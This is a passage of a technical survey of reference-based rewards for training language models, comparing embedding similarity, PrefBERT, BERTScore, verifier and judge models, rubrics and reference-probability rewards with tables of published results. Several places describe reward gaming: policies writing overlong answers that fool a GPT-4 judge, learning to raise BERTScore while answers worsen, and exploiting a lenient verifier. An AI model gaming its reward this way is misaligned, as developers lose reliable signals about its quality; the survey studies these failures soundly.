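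The factor of 4 spreads the result over roughly 0 to 1. It would cancel in GRPO if this were the only reward, but Pappone and colleagues added three others, each with a maximum of 1. These rewarded choosing the correct option, using the required tags, and writing out some reasoning first. Without the factor, differences in explanation quality would have had little effect on the total reward.

With this correction, the reference no longer gets the highest possible score. If its cosine with the average is 0.75, the reference scores 4 × (1 − 0.75) = 1, while a vector pointing along the difference between the (length-normalized) reference and average embeddings would score about 2.8. Perhaps no readable text has such an embedding, and Pappone and colleagues report that rewards stayed between 0 and 1 in practice. They acknowledge, however, that a model might find ways to game the reward.

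The researchers trained the model on textbooks, then on the tutors' explanations, and finally with GRPO for 1,000 steps, using six samples per question. Three language models then compared pairs of explanations for logic, mathematics and physics questions, and the researchers converted the results to Elo ratings, which are also used in chess.

| Training | Elo |
| --- | --- |
| GRPO, corrected cosine | 1554 |
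| GRPO, corrected cosine plus ROUGE-L | 1542 |
| GRPO, ROUGE-L | 1507 |
| Textbooks only | 1504 |
| Textbooks and explanations, no GRPO | 1485 |
| GRPO, language model as judge | 1481 |
| Baseline model | 1467 |

On the usual Elo scale, the 47-point lead over ROUGE-L means that judges would prefer the cosine-trained model's explanation about 57% of the time. This advantage is modest, and no human graded the explanations. All three main rewards produced the same accuracy, about 58% compared with 46.5% for the baseline, probably because every run also rewarded the correct option. Pappone and colleagues didn't report a run with uncorrected cosine, so the experiment supports embedding rewards in general more than it supports the subtraction.

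*Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) uses a different correction. It gives a reward of zero to any output whose cosine similarity s with the reference is at or below a threshold τ, and (s − τ)/(1 − τ) to the rest. The threshold is roughly the similarity that the model already reaches after initial fine-tuning. The zero reward keeps the policy from learning from differences between poor outputs. Outputs above the threshold are still ranked by raw cosine, so a fluent output with a wrong number keeps its advantage.

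### PrefBERT, a scorer trained on ratings

Li and colleagues replaced the formula with a trained model called PrefBERT. Its encoder, ModernBERT, has 150 million parameters, about a twentieth of the size of the reward model they compared it with. PrefBERT works as follows:

1. It takes the reference and the answer as one string, with a separator between them.
2. The encoder condenses the whole string into a single embedding h.
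3. A final layer computes σ(w · h + b), where w and b are learned weights and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result is the reward.

PrefBERT's training data consists of about 19,000 answers, each with a reference and a quality score from 1 to 5, which Li and colleagues describe as human ratings. They convert each score s to (s − 1)/4 and minimize the squared error of the prediction. Because the encoder processes both texts together, it can in principle learn that changing "3 hours" to "5 hours" matters more than substituting a synonym, which cosine similarity can't learn because it compares embeddings computed separately. But PrefBERT never receives the question, so it can measure an answer's relevance only against the reference.

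One published example shows how PrefBERT is intended to differ from BERTScore. Two answers to a request for a petition to save a canceled television series received human ratings of 1 and 4. BERTScore gave the lower-rated answer 0.82 and the higher-rated one 0.80, while PrefBERT gave them 0.45 and 0.82.

In the full test, Li and colleagues compared four rewards by running GRPO on about 29,500 prompts with long references. GPT-4 then rated answers to about 3,300 other prompts on a scale from 1 to 5. The table also gives the share of answers rated 4 or higher.

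| Reward | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct: mean | 4 or higher | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct: mean | 4 or higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 3.59 | 53.2% | 3.21 | 38.9% |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 40.7% | 2.62 | 8.8% |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 47.9% | 2.47 | 6.5% |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 70.7% | 3.74 | 65.4% |
| Reward model | 3.99 | 71.6% | 3.79 | 65.7% |

Both formulas lowered the ratings, severely for the smaller model. PrefBERT raised the 3B model's rating above that of the untrained 7B model from the same family (3.69), but not to that of the 72B model (4.13).

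Li and colleagues suggest that the formulas gave too weak a signal, since the 3B model's average reward rose by only 0.05 with ROUGE-L and 0.25 with BERTScore. But a rise of 0.25 looks large for BERTScore, because in the Reddit data of Krishnappa and colleagues, even rescaled scores for real answers were only 0.06 to 0.13 higher than those for unrelated ones. It is more likely that the model learned to raise its BERTScore and that this made its answers slightly worse.

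PrefBERT and the reward model were no longer tied when four of the paper's authors rated answers from the 3B models without knowing which model had written each one.

| Reward | Mean human rating | 4 or higher | Average length in words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 3.21 | 37.8% | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.31 | 41.7% | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.23 | 41.5% | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.36 | 51.0% | 258 |
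| Reward model | 2.55 | 31.7% | 710 |

With the reward model, the policy learned to write long answers, which reached the limit of 1,024 tokens by step 60. GPT-4 gave these answers the highest average score of any trained model, but the human raters found them wordy and placed them below the untrained model's. Language model judges are known to favor long answers, so GPT-4's scores for PrefBERT are probably a little too high as well, since the policy trained with it wrote answers a third longer than the untrained model's.

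The human evaluation supports PrefBERT less strongly than GPT-4's evaluation does. PrefBERT's mean rating is only 0.05 points above ROUGE-L's, and the two were almost level when the raters ranked the answers. The table of human ratings also contains an error, since PrefBERT's overall mean of 3.36 cannot be lower than its mean on each of the three datasets (3.5 to 3.6). Li and colleagues describe a sample of 150 prompts, but several of the overall percentages correspond exactly to whole numbers out of 82, so the real sample may have been smaller.

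It's also unclear how much PrefBERT depends on the reference. The share of the policy's answers that used Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, rose from 29% before training with PrefBERT to 81% after. PrefBERT may have learned what highly rated answers generally look like, in which case it works partly as an ordinary reward model. Scoring answers against mismatched references would test this, but Li and colleagues didn't report doing so.

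### BERTScore with stronger references

Two other studies found that training on BERTScore improved long answers, even from models already trained for conversation. *Learning from Reference Answers* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used BERTScore recall as the reward. For each prompt, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote three candidate references and the researchers kept the best. The policy then wrote two answers, and the update favored the one with the higher recall. Unlike GRPO, this method doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, and it has no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

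The table shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of a fixed baseline model on AlpacaEval 2, a set of general requests. The length-controlled rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. DPO and SimPO are established methods that learn from pairs of better and worse answers. Here, a model trained on preferences labeled the pairs.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Win rate | Length-controlled | Average length in characters |
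| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 25.3% | 26.0% | 1,977 |
| BERTScore recall | 47.0% | 38.9% | 2,433 |
| DPO | 37.9% | 40.3% | 1,921 |
| SimPO | 40.5% | 44.7% | 1,829 |

BERTScore has the highest plain win rate of the three methods but the lowest length-controlled win rate. On Mistral-7B-Instruct it came second on the length-controlled rate, with 31.5% against 32.1% for SimPO and 26.8% for DPO. Using recall predictably leads to longer answers, since every additional token is another chance to match something in the reference. To discourage length, Zhao and colleagues multiplied the reward by 1 + 1/(40 + length in tokens), but they found that this had little effect. Going from 100 to 400 tokens changes the factor by only half a percent. Precision has the opposite bias, as the Reddit experiment showed, so the choice between recall and precision also affects whether answers tend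 to get longer or shorter.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared scorers more directly in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*. They first fine-tuned two models on references from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. Each model then wrote five answers to each of 60,000 prompts. A scorer picked the best and worst of the five, and the researchers trained the model on those pairs with DPO. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval and the score on Arena-Hard.

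| Scorer | Llama-3-8B: AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B: AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (fine-tuning only) | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Using BERTScore as the reward beat fine-tuning in every column, but its gain was only a quarter to two thirds of the reward model's. It beat ROUGE in three of the four columns, mostly by small margins, so embeddings improved on plain word matching less than one might expect.

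BERTScore helped in these two studies but did harm in the experiment with PrefBERT, most likely because the references differed in quality. Many of Li and colleagues' references, such as those from Reddit users and an older OpenAI model, were probably worse than what Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct could already write. Rewarding the policy for resembling such references makes its answers worse.

A safety experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained Alpaca-7B, an early chat model, with BERTScore and compared its replies with those of a model that had gone through three rounds of conventional safety training, using 83 harmful or inappropriate requests. The BERTScore-trained model gave the more harmless reply 14% of the time when its references were selected from an existing dataset, and 48% of the time when they came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Other scorers did worse with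 the same stronger references, reaching 29% for METEOR and 20% for EmbedLlama, another embedding-based score.

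## Rewards from a language model that compares two answers

Word counts and embeddings measure similarity the same way for every question. A language model can read the question, the reference and the new answer together, and a developer can tell it in plain words what to look for. It can recognize that varicella and chickenpox are the same disease, and it can treat a changed dose as more serious than a changed adjective. The instruction becomes part of the reward, because changing it can change how the model judges the same answer.

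Researchers usually call the comparing model a verifier if it returns yes or no, and a judge if it grades or ranks answers. Most of the evidence is about verifiers that check answers of a few words. In the two main studies of long answers, judges given the reference produced better models than judges without it, but only one of the studies used reinforcement learning.

### Five questions about the same answer

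*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from its medical training data. A 65-kilogram patient has severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood), with a base deficit of 40 milliequivalents (mEq) per liter. The task is to determine how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. In the reference answer, the full requirement is 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq, but the recommended dose is about 150 mEq, with a warning against correcting too fast.

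Suppose the policy writes two answers:

- **Long:** "The full requirement is 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq. Replacing all of it quickly risks overcorrection, so give half, 390 mEq, over the first four hours, then repeat the blood tests."
- **Short:** "Give about 150 mEq over the first four hours."

A developer could ask the comparer any of five questions, and a careful comparer might respond like this:

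| Question | Long answer | Short answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is it equivalent to the reference? | No, the dose differs | Yes, if only the dose counts |
| Does it contain the reference's claims? | Most of them, but not the dose | Only the dose |
| Does it contradict the reference? | Yes, on the dose | No |
| How good is it from 1 to 10, given the reference? | Depends on the weight of the dose | Depends on the weight of the explanation |
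| Which answer is closer to the reference? | Closer in reasoning | Closer in recommendation |

Gunjal and colleagues made the second question precise by having a language model turn the reference into seven criteria, each with a label. In one version of their reward, an essential criterion has a weight of 1, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and avoiding a listed pitfall 0.9. The reward is the total weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the total weight of all seven, here 5.3. The long answer applies the formula, shows the steps, explains why the correction should be partial and avoids the pitfall, so its reward is 3.3/5.3, or 0.62. The short answer gets credit only for the dose and for avoiding the pitfall, so its reward is 1.9/5.3, or 0.36. This reward therefore favors the long answer, whose dose is 2.6 times the recommended one, while an equivalence check that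 looks only at the dose favors the short answer.

Two of the questions also leave gaps. Checking whether an answer contains the reference's claims doesn't penalize false additions. Omissions go unpenalized if the judge checks only for contradictions, since even an empty answer contradicts nothing. A grade from 1 to 10 can cover everything, but it leaves the weighting of each part to the judge, and that weighting may change from one answer to the next.

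### General-Reasoner's verifier

Equivalence is easiest to judge when the answer is short, and Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) built the training data for *General-Reasoner* around short answers. They started with about 5 million questions from educational websites and forums, went back to the original pages for human-written answers, and had Gemini 1.5 Pro pick out the questions with short, checkable answers. They then had Gemini 2.0 Flash attempt each question eight times, and dropped those it always got right as too easy and those it always got wrong as probably faulty. About 230,000 questions remained, in subjects from physics to finance.

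Ma and colleagues considered a model like Gemini too expensive for checking every answer during training, so they trained a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters on Gemini's attempts and its verdicts on them. The verifier receives the question, the reference and the short final answer extracted from the policy's output, writes out some reasoning, and ends with true or false. It can recognize that "4.9 N·m" and "4.9 J" are the same amount of work, which a rule-based checker missed. A correct answer gets a reward of 1, minus up to 0.5 if its length differs from the reference's. An output with no identifiable final answer gets −0.5.

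In a sample of 50,000 answers that Gemini had accepted, the rule-based checker accepted 22.2% and the trained verifier accepted 78.7%. This test covers only false negatives, not how often the verifier accepts a wrong answer.

Training with GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, from 47.7% to 58.9%. The gains were largest in technical subjects.

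| MMLU-Pro subject | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemistry | 45.1 | 62.1 |
| Mathematics | 58.9 | 75.5 |
| Physics | 50.0 | 62.4 |
| Health | 46.6 | 57.8 |
| History | 39.1 | 47.0 |
| Law | 25.5 | 32.1 |

The verifier accounts for only a small part of this. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 120 steps with either a rule-based checker or the trained verifier, the run with the verifier scored 2.0 points higher on MMLU-Pro (60.1 against 58.1) and 0.4 points higher on mathematics. The verifier accepted more than three times as many of the answers that Gemini considered correct, but the gain was small, probably because a policy can learn to write its answers in the form that the rules accept, after which the rules make fewer mistakes. However, the rule-based run levelled off at around step 60, while the other kept improving.

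### Using the verifier's confidence as the reward

Su and colleagues trained a larger verifier, RM-7B, for the college exam questions described earlier, whose reference answers average about four words. They ran reinforcement learning on 40,000 questions, with four sampled answers to each, and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct decide whether each answer matched the reference. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the resulting 160,000 verdicts. The answers came from a policy that was still training, so they included the kinds of untidy output the verifier would later have to judge.

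RM-7B reads only the last line of the policy's output, where the policy is supposed to state its conclusion. Its verdict can serve as a binary reward, 1 for yes and 0 for no. Su and colleagues also tried a soft reward based on the probabilities that the verifier gives to the two verdicts:

reward = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

If the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the reward is 0.75. A doubtful match therefore scores between a clear match and a clear mismatch.

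The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training Qwen2.5-7B with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than GRPO. The last column includes questions that fit none of the four fields.

| Reward | Science and engineering | Social sciences | Humanities | Applied sciences | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 16.3 | 14.9 | 15.2 | 13.3 | 15.0 |
| Rules | 25.3 | 26.6 | 27.7 | 21.1 | 24.2 |
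| RM-7B, binary | 29.0 | 29.1 | 28.4 | 23.8 | 27.3 |
| RM-7B, soft | 32.7 | 32.8 | 35.6 | 28.6 | 31.2 |

The soft reward helped most in the humanities, where it added 7.2 points to the binary result. It made almost no difference on school mathematics. In a sample of 3,000 soft rewards from mathematics training, more than 90% were either below 0.1 or at least 0.9, so they were already nearly binary.

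These scores probably overstate RM-7B's performance somewhat, because it learned to reproduce the verdicts of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which also graded the final test. If both models wrongly accept a certain kind of answer, training encourages that answer and the test counts it as correct. The shared errors can't be very common on ordinary answers, since Qwen agreed with human graders on 92.9% of 500 test answers, and GPT-4o agreed with them on 93.2%. In the applied sciences, which include medicine, the figures were 89.1% and 90.8%.

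Training with a weak judge can make a policy worse. When Su and colleagues used an ordinary 7-billion-parameter chat model for the soft reward, without the extra training, REINFORCE lowered the policy's score from 15.0% to 10.9%. They suggest that small models give correct answers unduly low probabilities even when their yes-or-no verdicts are right. With GRPO, the policy scored 27.1% using the same judge and 27.0% using the 72-billion-parameter judge. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may have amplified the small differences between rewards, although the GRPO runs also used eight samples per question instead of four.

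Su and colleagues also trained on two datasets with longer references, written by web users or language models. With GRPO, RM-7B scored 49.3% against 33.1% for the rules on the first dataset, and 44.0% against 28.1% on the second. But the verifier's instructions still include only the final line of each answer. One reference is a paragraph-long proof that a linearly independent set of vectors can't be larger than a basis, and an answer's final line can state that conclusion without proving it. The results therefore show that the method can work with longer references, but not that it can check long answers in full.

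### When the choice of verifier matters

The choice of verifier made only a small difference in *General-Reasoner*, but Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, found that its effect depends on the type of answer. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two datasets. DeepScaleR consists of competition problems, most of which have a number as the answer. The Principia Collection requires equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions, which have many equivalent forms. Its answers are still single mathematical expressions, so this is evidence about hard-to-check answers rather than long prose.

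The researchers compared Math-Verify, a rule-based checker, with Ma and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter verifier and with GPT-OSS-120B, a general language model. They also measured how often each agreed with human annotators on 168 disputed pairs of expressions. The training columns show average scores across mathematics and science benchmarks, on which the untrained model averaged 13.31.

| Verifier | Agreement with humans | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Principia |
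| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Math-Verify | 5.95% | 28.67 | 16.30 |
| General-Reasoner's verifier | 82.74% | 29.93 | 9.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.24% | 30.45 | 31.80 |

The best and worst verifiers were less than 2 points apart on the easily checked data but 22 points apart on the harder data, where General-Reasoner's verifier left the model worse than before training.

The agreement figures make Math-Verify look worse than it is, because all 168 pairs are cases where it disagreed with OpenAI's o3 model, and o3 was usually right. Math-Verify does much better on ordinary answers, but trivial differences can still make it fail. For example, it rejected −4*in* when the reference was −4*ni*, because the symbols were in a different order and the *i* was formatted differently.

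More surprisingly, the verifier with 82.74% agreement produced a worse model than Math-Verify did. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can ruin training. The type of mistake probably matters more than the number of mistakes. A rule-based checker errs mostly by rejecting correct answers, which weakens the training signal, whereas a lenient verifier accepts wrong answers, which the policy can learn to produce. The score of the policy trained with General-Reasoner's verifier fell from 12.5% to 0.42% on a 2024 mathematics competition, which looks more like learning the wrong behavior than failing to learn.

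GPT-OSS-120B also had an advantage on the Principia data because it had generated both the problems and the references. To produce each reference, it attempted the problem eight times, judged which answers were equivalent, and kept the one that most attempts agreed on. Some of its lead may come from using the same standard of equivalence to produce the references and to compare answers with them.

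In *VerifyBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence that General-Reasoner's verifier is too lenient. They collected about 4,000 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, and had the model QwQ-32B answer them. Human experts then labeled each response right or wrong by judging whether its conclusion matched the reference. The responses average 4,553 tokens, most of which are reasoning. The table shows results when verifiers could read the full response and write up to about 4,000 tokens before giving a verdict. Recall is the share of correct answers that a verifier accepts.

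| Verifier | Accuracy | Recall | Accuracy in mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B (general model) | 91.1% | 93.7% | 85.4% |
| xVerify-9B-C (trained verifier) | 90.9% | 88.7% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-32B (general model) | 84.7% | 90.3% | 74.7% |
| General-Reasoner's verifier | 79.0% | 93.0% | 68.8% |

General-Reasoner's verifier accepted 93% of the correct answers, but only 79% of its verdicts were right overall. Since roughly half of the responses were correct, it must have accepted about a third of the wrong ones. Ma and colleagues' agreement test could not have revealed this because it used only answers that Gemini had accepted.

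xVerify-9B-C has the opposite weakness. It rejected more than a third of the correct mathematics answers, and its high overall accuracy depends on being right about most of the wrong ones. *VerifyBench* recommends combining the two kinds, with a general model to find possible matches and a specialized verifier to filter out errors. It also concludes that specialized verifiers are the more accurate group, but a general model has the best overall accuracy in this table, and the larger Qwen3-32B does worse than Qwen3-14B. Neither special training nor size guarantees a good verifier.

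### Grading long medical answers

For an answer like the one about bicarbonate, a yes-or-no verdict discards most of the useful information. Gunjal and colleagues compared three ways of grading such answers from 1 to 10. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others. GPT-4o-mini gave the rewards, and the training differed in what it received along with the prompt and the answer:

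- With nothing else, it rated the answer on its own judgment, and the trained policy scored 23.9% on the test.
- With the reference answer, it rated the new answer by comparison, and the policy scored 31.7%.
- With criteria that o3-mini had written after reading the reference, it gave one overall rating based on them, and the policy scored 35.9%.

This is the most direct evidence that a reference helps a language model judge give better rewards for long answers. With the same judge and rating scale, the reference added 7.8 points. Turning the reference into criteria added another 4.2 points, even though the judge no longer saw the reference. Criteria written by physicians did about as well (34.8%).

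The last 4.2 points are harder to interpret than the first 7.8 because HealthBench grades answers against criteria, so a policy trained on criteria is trained in the same format as the test. Gunjal and colleagues also trained on a separate set of 20,000 medical questions, and describe the advantage of criteria over direct comparison with the reference there as small but consistent.

The criteria also contain more than the reference does. In one chemistry example, the whole reference is "Boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene." The model that wrote the criteria turned this into seven requirements, including an explanation of polarity, a discussion of solubility constants and an account of how "immulcifiers" (apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers" copied from the question) affect solubility. A reward based on these criteria depends mostly on requirements that a stronger model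 added, and only one fact comes from the reference.

Criteria made the choice of judge less important. Across judges of different sizes, policies trained on criteria scored 25.0% to 27.9%, while those trained on ratings without criteria or references scored 22.0% to 25.4%. Criteria helped most with the smallest judge, a 7-billion-parameter model. A small model may struggle to rate a whole medical answer but still be able to check whether it mentions the risk of overcorrection.

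### Choosing between two answers

Shi and colleagues wrote two prompts for judges that compare two answers with the help of a reference. With RefEval, the judge picks the answer that better follows the user's instruction. The prompt includes instructions to check facts and numbers against the reference, consider what makes the reference successful, and discourage material that goes beyond it. With RefMatch, the judge picks the answer that is more similar to the reference in meaning and style.

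The test of both prompts used 11 open models as judges and five datasets where people had marked the better answer in each pair, so guessing would be right half the time. GPT-4o, which is stronger than any of the judges, wrote most of the references. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the answer that came first.

| Prompt | Average accuracy | Accuracy on pairs designed to mislead |
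| --- | --- | --- |
| Shi and colleagues' prompt without a reference | 73.7% | 67.8% |
| Earlier prompt with a reference (LLMBar) | 74.0% | 66.3% |
| Earlier prompt with a reference (HREF) | 74.8% | 62.3% |
| RefMatch | 77.7% | 74.1% |
| RefEval | 79.1% | 74.9% |

A reference therefore helps little unless the prompt explains how to use it. The two earlier prompts included a reference but gave limited guidance on using it, and they barely beat the prompt without one. RefMatch did well even though it has the judge compare the answers only on similarity to the reference, which suggests that when a much stronger model writes the reference, the more similar answer is usually the better one. References also made the judges agree with each other more often, with average pairwise agreement rising from 76.6% without a reference to 81.4% with RefEval.

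Under both prompts, an answer gets some credit for matching the reference's style or length. RefEval, for example, has the judge favor brief answers unless the user asks for an explanation. This may help on the five test sets but would be a poor rule for the bicarbonate question.

Shi and colleagues then used reference-guided judging to train a model with direct preference optimization (DPO), an offline method, rather than in a reinforcement learning loop. DPO takes a fixed set of answer pairs and makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one, compared with the model's probabilities before this training. Because the judge doesn't evaluate new answers as the policy changes, the policy has less opportunity to learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

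The procedure was the same as in their tests of ROUGE and BERTScore, except that each model judged its own answers with access to the reference. The table compares the results with three from the earlier tests.

| Scorer | Llama-3-8B: AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B: AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (fine-tuning only) | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
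| Reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |
| The model itself, with the reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

The models did about as well with their own judgments as with those of a separately trained reward model, and Qwen did slightly better with its own. This is useful to a developer who has good references but no preference data.

The reference accounted for only part of the improvement, however. On average, self-judging with the reference beat fine-tuning alone by 20.2 points on AlpacaEval and 17.1 on Arena-Hard, and beat self-judging without the reference by 5.3 and 3.6 points. About three quarters of the gain therefore remained when the judge had no reference, although both versions started from a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-V3's answers.

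### Cost and accuracy compared with formulas

In experiments that tested both kinds of reward, a capable language model usually worked better than simple formulas. In Shi and colleagues' study, the language model's reward beat BERTScore by more than 14 points on AlpacaEval for both models, and by 5.7 and 9.6 points on Arena-Hard.

An earlier version of Su and colleagues' paper reports a similar result for short answers. It tested Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. With this reward, the policy answered 20.3% of the college questions correctly, compared with 31.2% for the soft reward from RM-7B and 24.2% for a simple check of whether the reference occurs in the answer. When the reference is four words long, every extra word in a correct answer lowers its Jaccard score. On school mathematics,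 where references average 34 to 54 words, training with Jaccard similarity lowered accuracy from 43.4% to 41.7%, while RM-7B's soft reward raised it to 62.2%.

Better formulas can still compete with language model judges. Jiang and colleagues' keyword matching beat GPT-4o-mini with a checklist on all three of their models, and the corrected cosine beat a language model judge in Pappone and colleagues' study of exam explanations.

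None of these comparisons weighs the gain in quality against all the computation the judge needs, but the number of verdicts gives some idea of it. Aggarwal and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each of 256 prompts per training step, so their verifier made 8,192 comparisons per step and about 8 million over a 1,000-step run. A formula can make these comparisons on ordinary processors, while a 120-billion-parameter model needs its own specialized hardware. Checking each criterion separately, as in one version of Gunjal and colleagues' method, multiplies the number of verdicts by about 7.5, the average number of criteria per question. Having the judge read all the criteria and give a single rating avoids this increase, and that version also produced the better policies.

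Another way to save money is to call the model only when simple code can't decide. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026), in *AutoVerifier*, collected a verifier's recurring mistakes on 5,000 examples and turned some of them into small programs that, for instance, convert units or compare rounded numbers. Each program returns correct, incorrect or no decision, and GPT-5.4-Mini judges the answers the programs leave undecided. On four answer-checking benchmarks, exact matching averaged 57.4% accuracy, Math-Verify 65.8% and GPT-5.4-Mini with the benchmarks' own prompts 91.0%. The combination reached 93.1% and needed 32% fewer calls to the model.

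Even these checks depend on the question. Replacing 1 + π with 1 + 3.14 is wrong in an exact calculation but may be fine in an engineering problem. Programs like these also need something definite to compare, such as a number, a unit or a choice from a list. They could check the 150 mEq in the bicarbonate answer, but not whether its explanation of the risk makes sense.

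## Rewards from the probability of the reference text

A language model can assign a probability to any text, including text it didn't write. The policy can therefore replace the comparer, and the reward then depends on the probability it assigns to the reference answer after its own reasoning. If the reasoning about sodium bicarbonate leads toward a dose of 150 mEq, the words "150 mEq" become more probable, and if it leads toward 390 mEq, they become less probable.

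Rewarding a model for the probability it assigns to the reference text works about as well as training with a verifier when the reference is only a few words. For long references, the most direct version of this reward gives almost no signal. Other versions still raise the probability of the reference, but in the main study of long answers they did so by nearly eliminating the model's reasoning.

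The reward takes four steps to compute:

1. The policy writes out its reasoning.
2. A program discards any answer that follows and puts the reference answer in its place.
3. The policy processes the combined text once. This gives a probability for each reference token, given the question, the reasoning and the reference tokens before it.
4. A formula combines these probabilities into one number.

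The third step generates no text, so it is cheap. In *NOVER* (2025), it takes only about 5% of the training time.

### VeriFree and exact matching

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, use the probability of the whole reference as the reward and call the method VeriFree. For a question x, reasoning z and a reference y\* of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the reward is

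R = π(y\*|x,z) = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

This equals the average reward under exact matching. Suppose the policy instead sampled an answer y after the same reasoning, and a program gave it 1 if it was identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. The expected reward would be

Σ π(y|x,z) · 1[y = y\*] = π(y\*|x,z)

The sum runs over all possible answers, and every term is zero except the one for the reference.

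The two rewards therefore update the policy in the same direction on average, but VeriFree removes the randomness that comes from sampling an answer. If the policy gives "150 mEq" a probability of 0.3 after a given piece of reasoning, exact matching gives a reward of 1 in 30% of samples and 0 in the rest, a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, while VeriFree gives 0.3 every time. The reasoning still varies between samples, but Zhou and colleagues prove that the variance of the resulting update is never higher than with exact matching.

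VeriFree also inherits the strictness of exact matching, although adding equivalent answers to a set of mathematics problems improved results only slightly.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with reference answers shorter than seven tokens. On MMLU-Pro, VeriFree raised the 8B model's score from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% for training with General-Reasoner's verifier. The 1.7B model scored 46.9% with VeriFree and 47.0% with the verifier. VeriFree does not need a second model, but matching this verifier is a modest achievement because the verifier is known to accept many wrong answers.

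### Why long references need a different formula

Suppose the policy gives every token of the reference a probability of 0.8. The value of the reward then depends heavily on the formula.

| Reward | Formula | 5-token reference | 200-token reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ | 0.33 | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Mean token probability | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Log-probability | log p₁ + … + log pₙ | −1.1 | −44.6 |
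| Mean log-probability | (log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n | −0.22 | −0.22 |

With a reward of 4 × 10⁻²⁰, the policy learns almost nothing. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would enlarge the differences between samples, but a small improvement per token would then let one sample dominate the group. If a sample's reasoning raises the probability of each token from 0.80 to 0.81, the 200-token reference becomes about 12 times as probable.

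*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean token probability instead. In the paper's example, the token probabilities of a three-token reference change from (0.01, 0.7, 0.9) to (0.05, 0.7, 0.9), perhaps because the first word has a synonym. The product increases fivefold, while the mean only rises from 0.537 to 0.550.

The method also computes the same score without any reasoning, subtracts it from the reward, and sets negative results to zero. The subtraction alone cancels out of the group-relative advantages, so any benefit must come from the cutoff at zero, either because it gives all unhelpful reasoning the same reward or because it changes which prompts remain in training. The method drops prompts whose rewards vary little. Removing both the subtraction and the cutoff lowered scores on two science and mathematics benchmarks by 2.7 and 2.4 points.

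*RLPR* used about 77,000 non-mathematical questions from General-Reasoner's data, so its results are also evidence about short answers. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on seven benchmarks from 40.9 to 53.6, compared with 52.0 for General-Reasoner and 49.4 for VeriFree. When Yu and colleagues replaced the mean with the product, the score on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, fell from 55.4 to 33.5, below the 41.4 the model scored before training.

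As with BERTScore, averaging makes a single error count for less in a long reference. If the reasoning leads to the wrong dose, the probability of one token in a 200-token reference might drop from 0.9 to 0.01, which lowers the mean probability by only 0.0045. The log-probability falls by 4.5, so it is much more sensitive to the error. *NOVER* bases its reward on perplexity, the exponential of the negative mean log-probability, but first divides the exponent by a factor that grows with the length of the reasoning.

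### Two updates in one

With a log-probability reward, the policy has two roles: it writes the reasoning, and it supplies the probability that serves as the reward. Training can improve either. The gradient, which gives the direction of the update, therefore has two terms:

∇J = E[ log π(y\*|x,z) · ∇log π(z|x) + ∇log π(y\*|x,z) ]

The reasoning term, before the plus sign, is ordinary reinforcement learning. It reinforces reasoning that makes the reference more probable. In practice, each sample is weighted relative to the other samples for the same prompt, as in GRPO.

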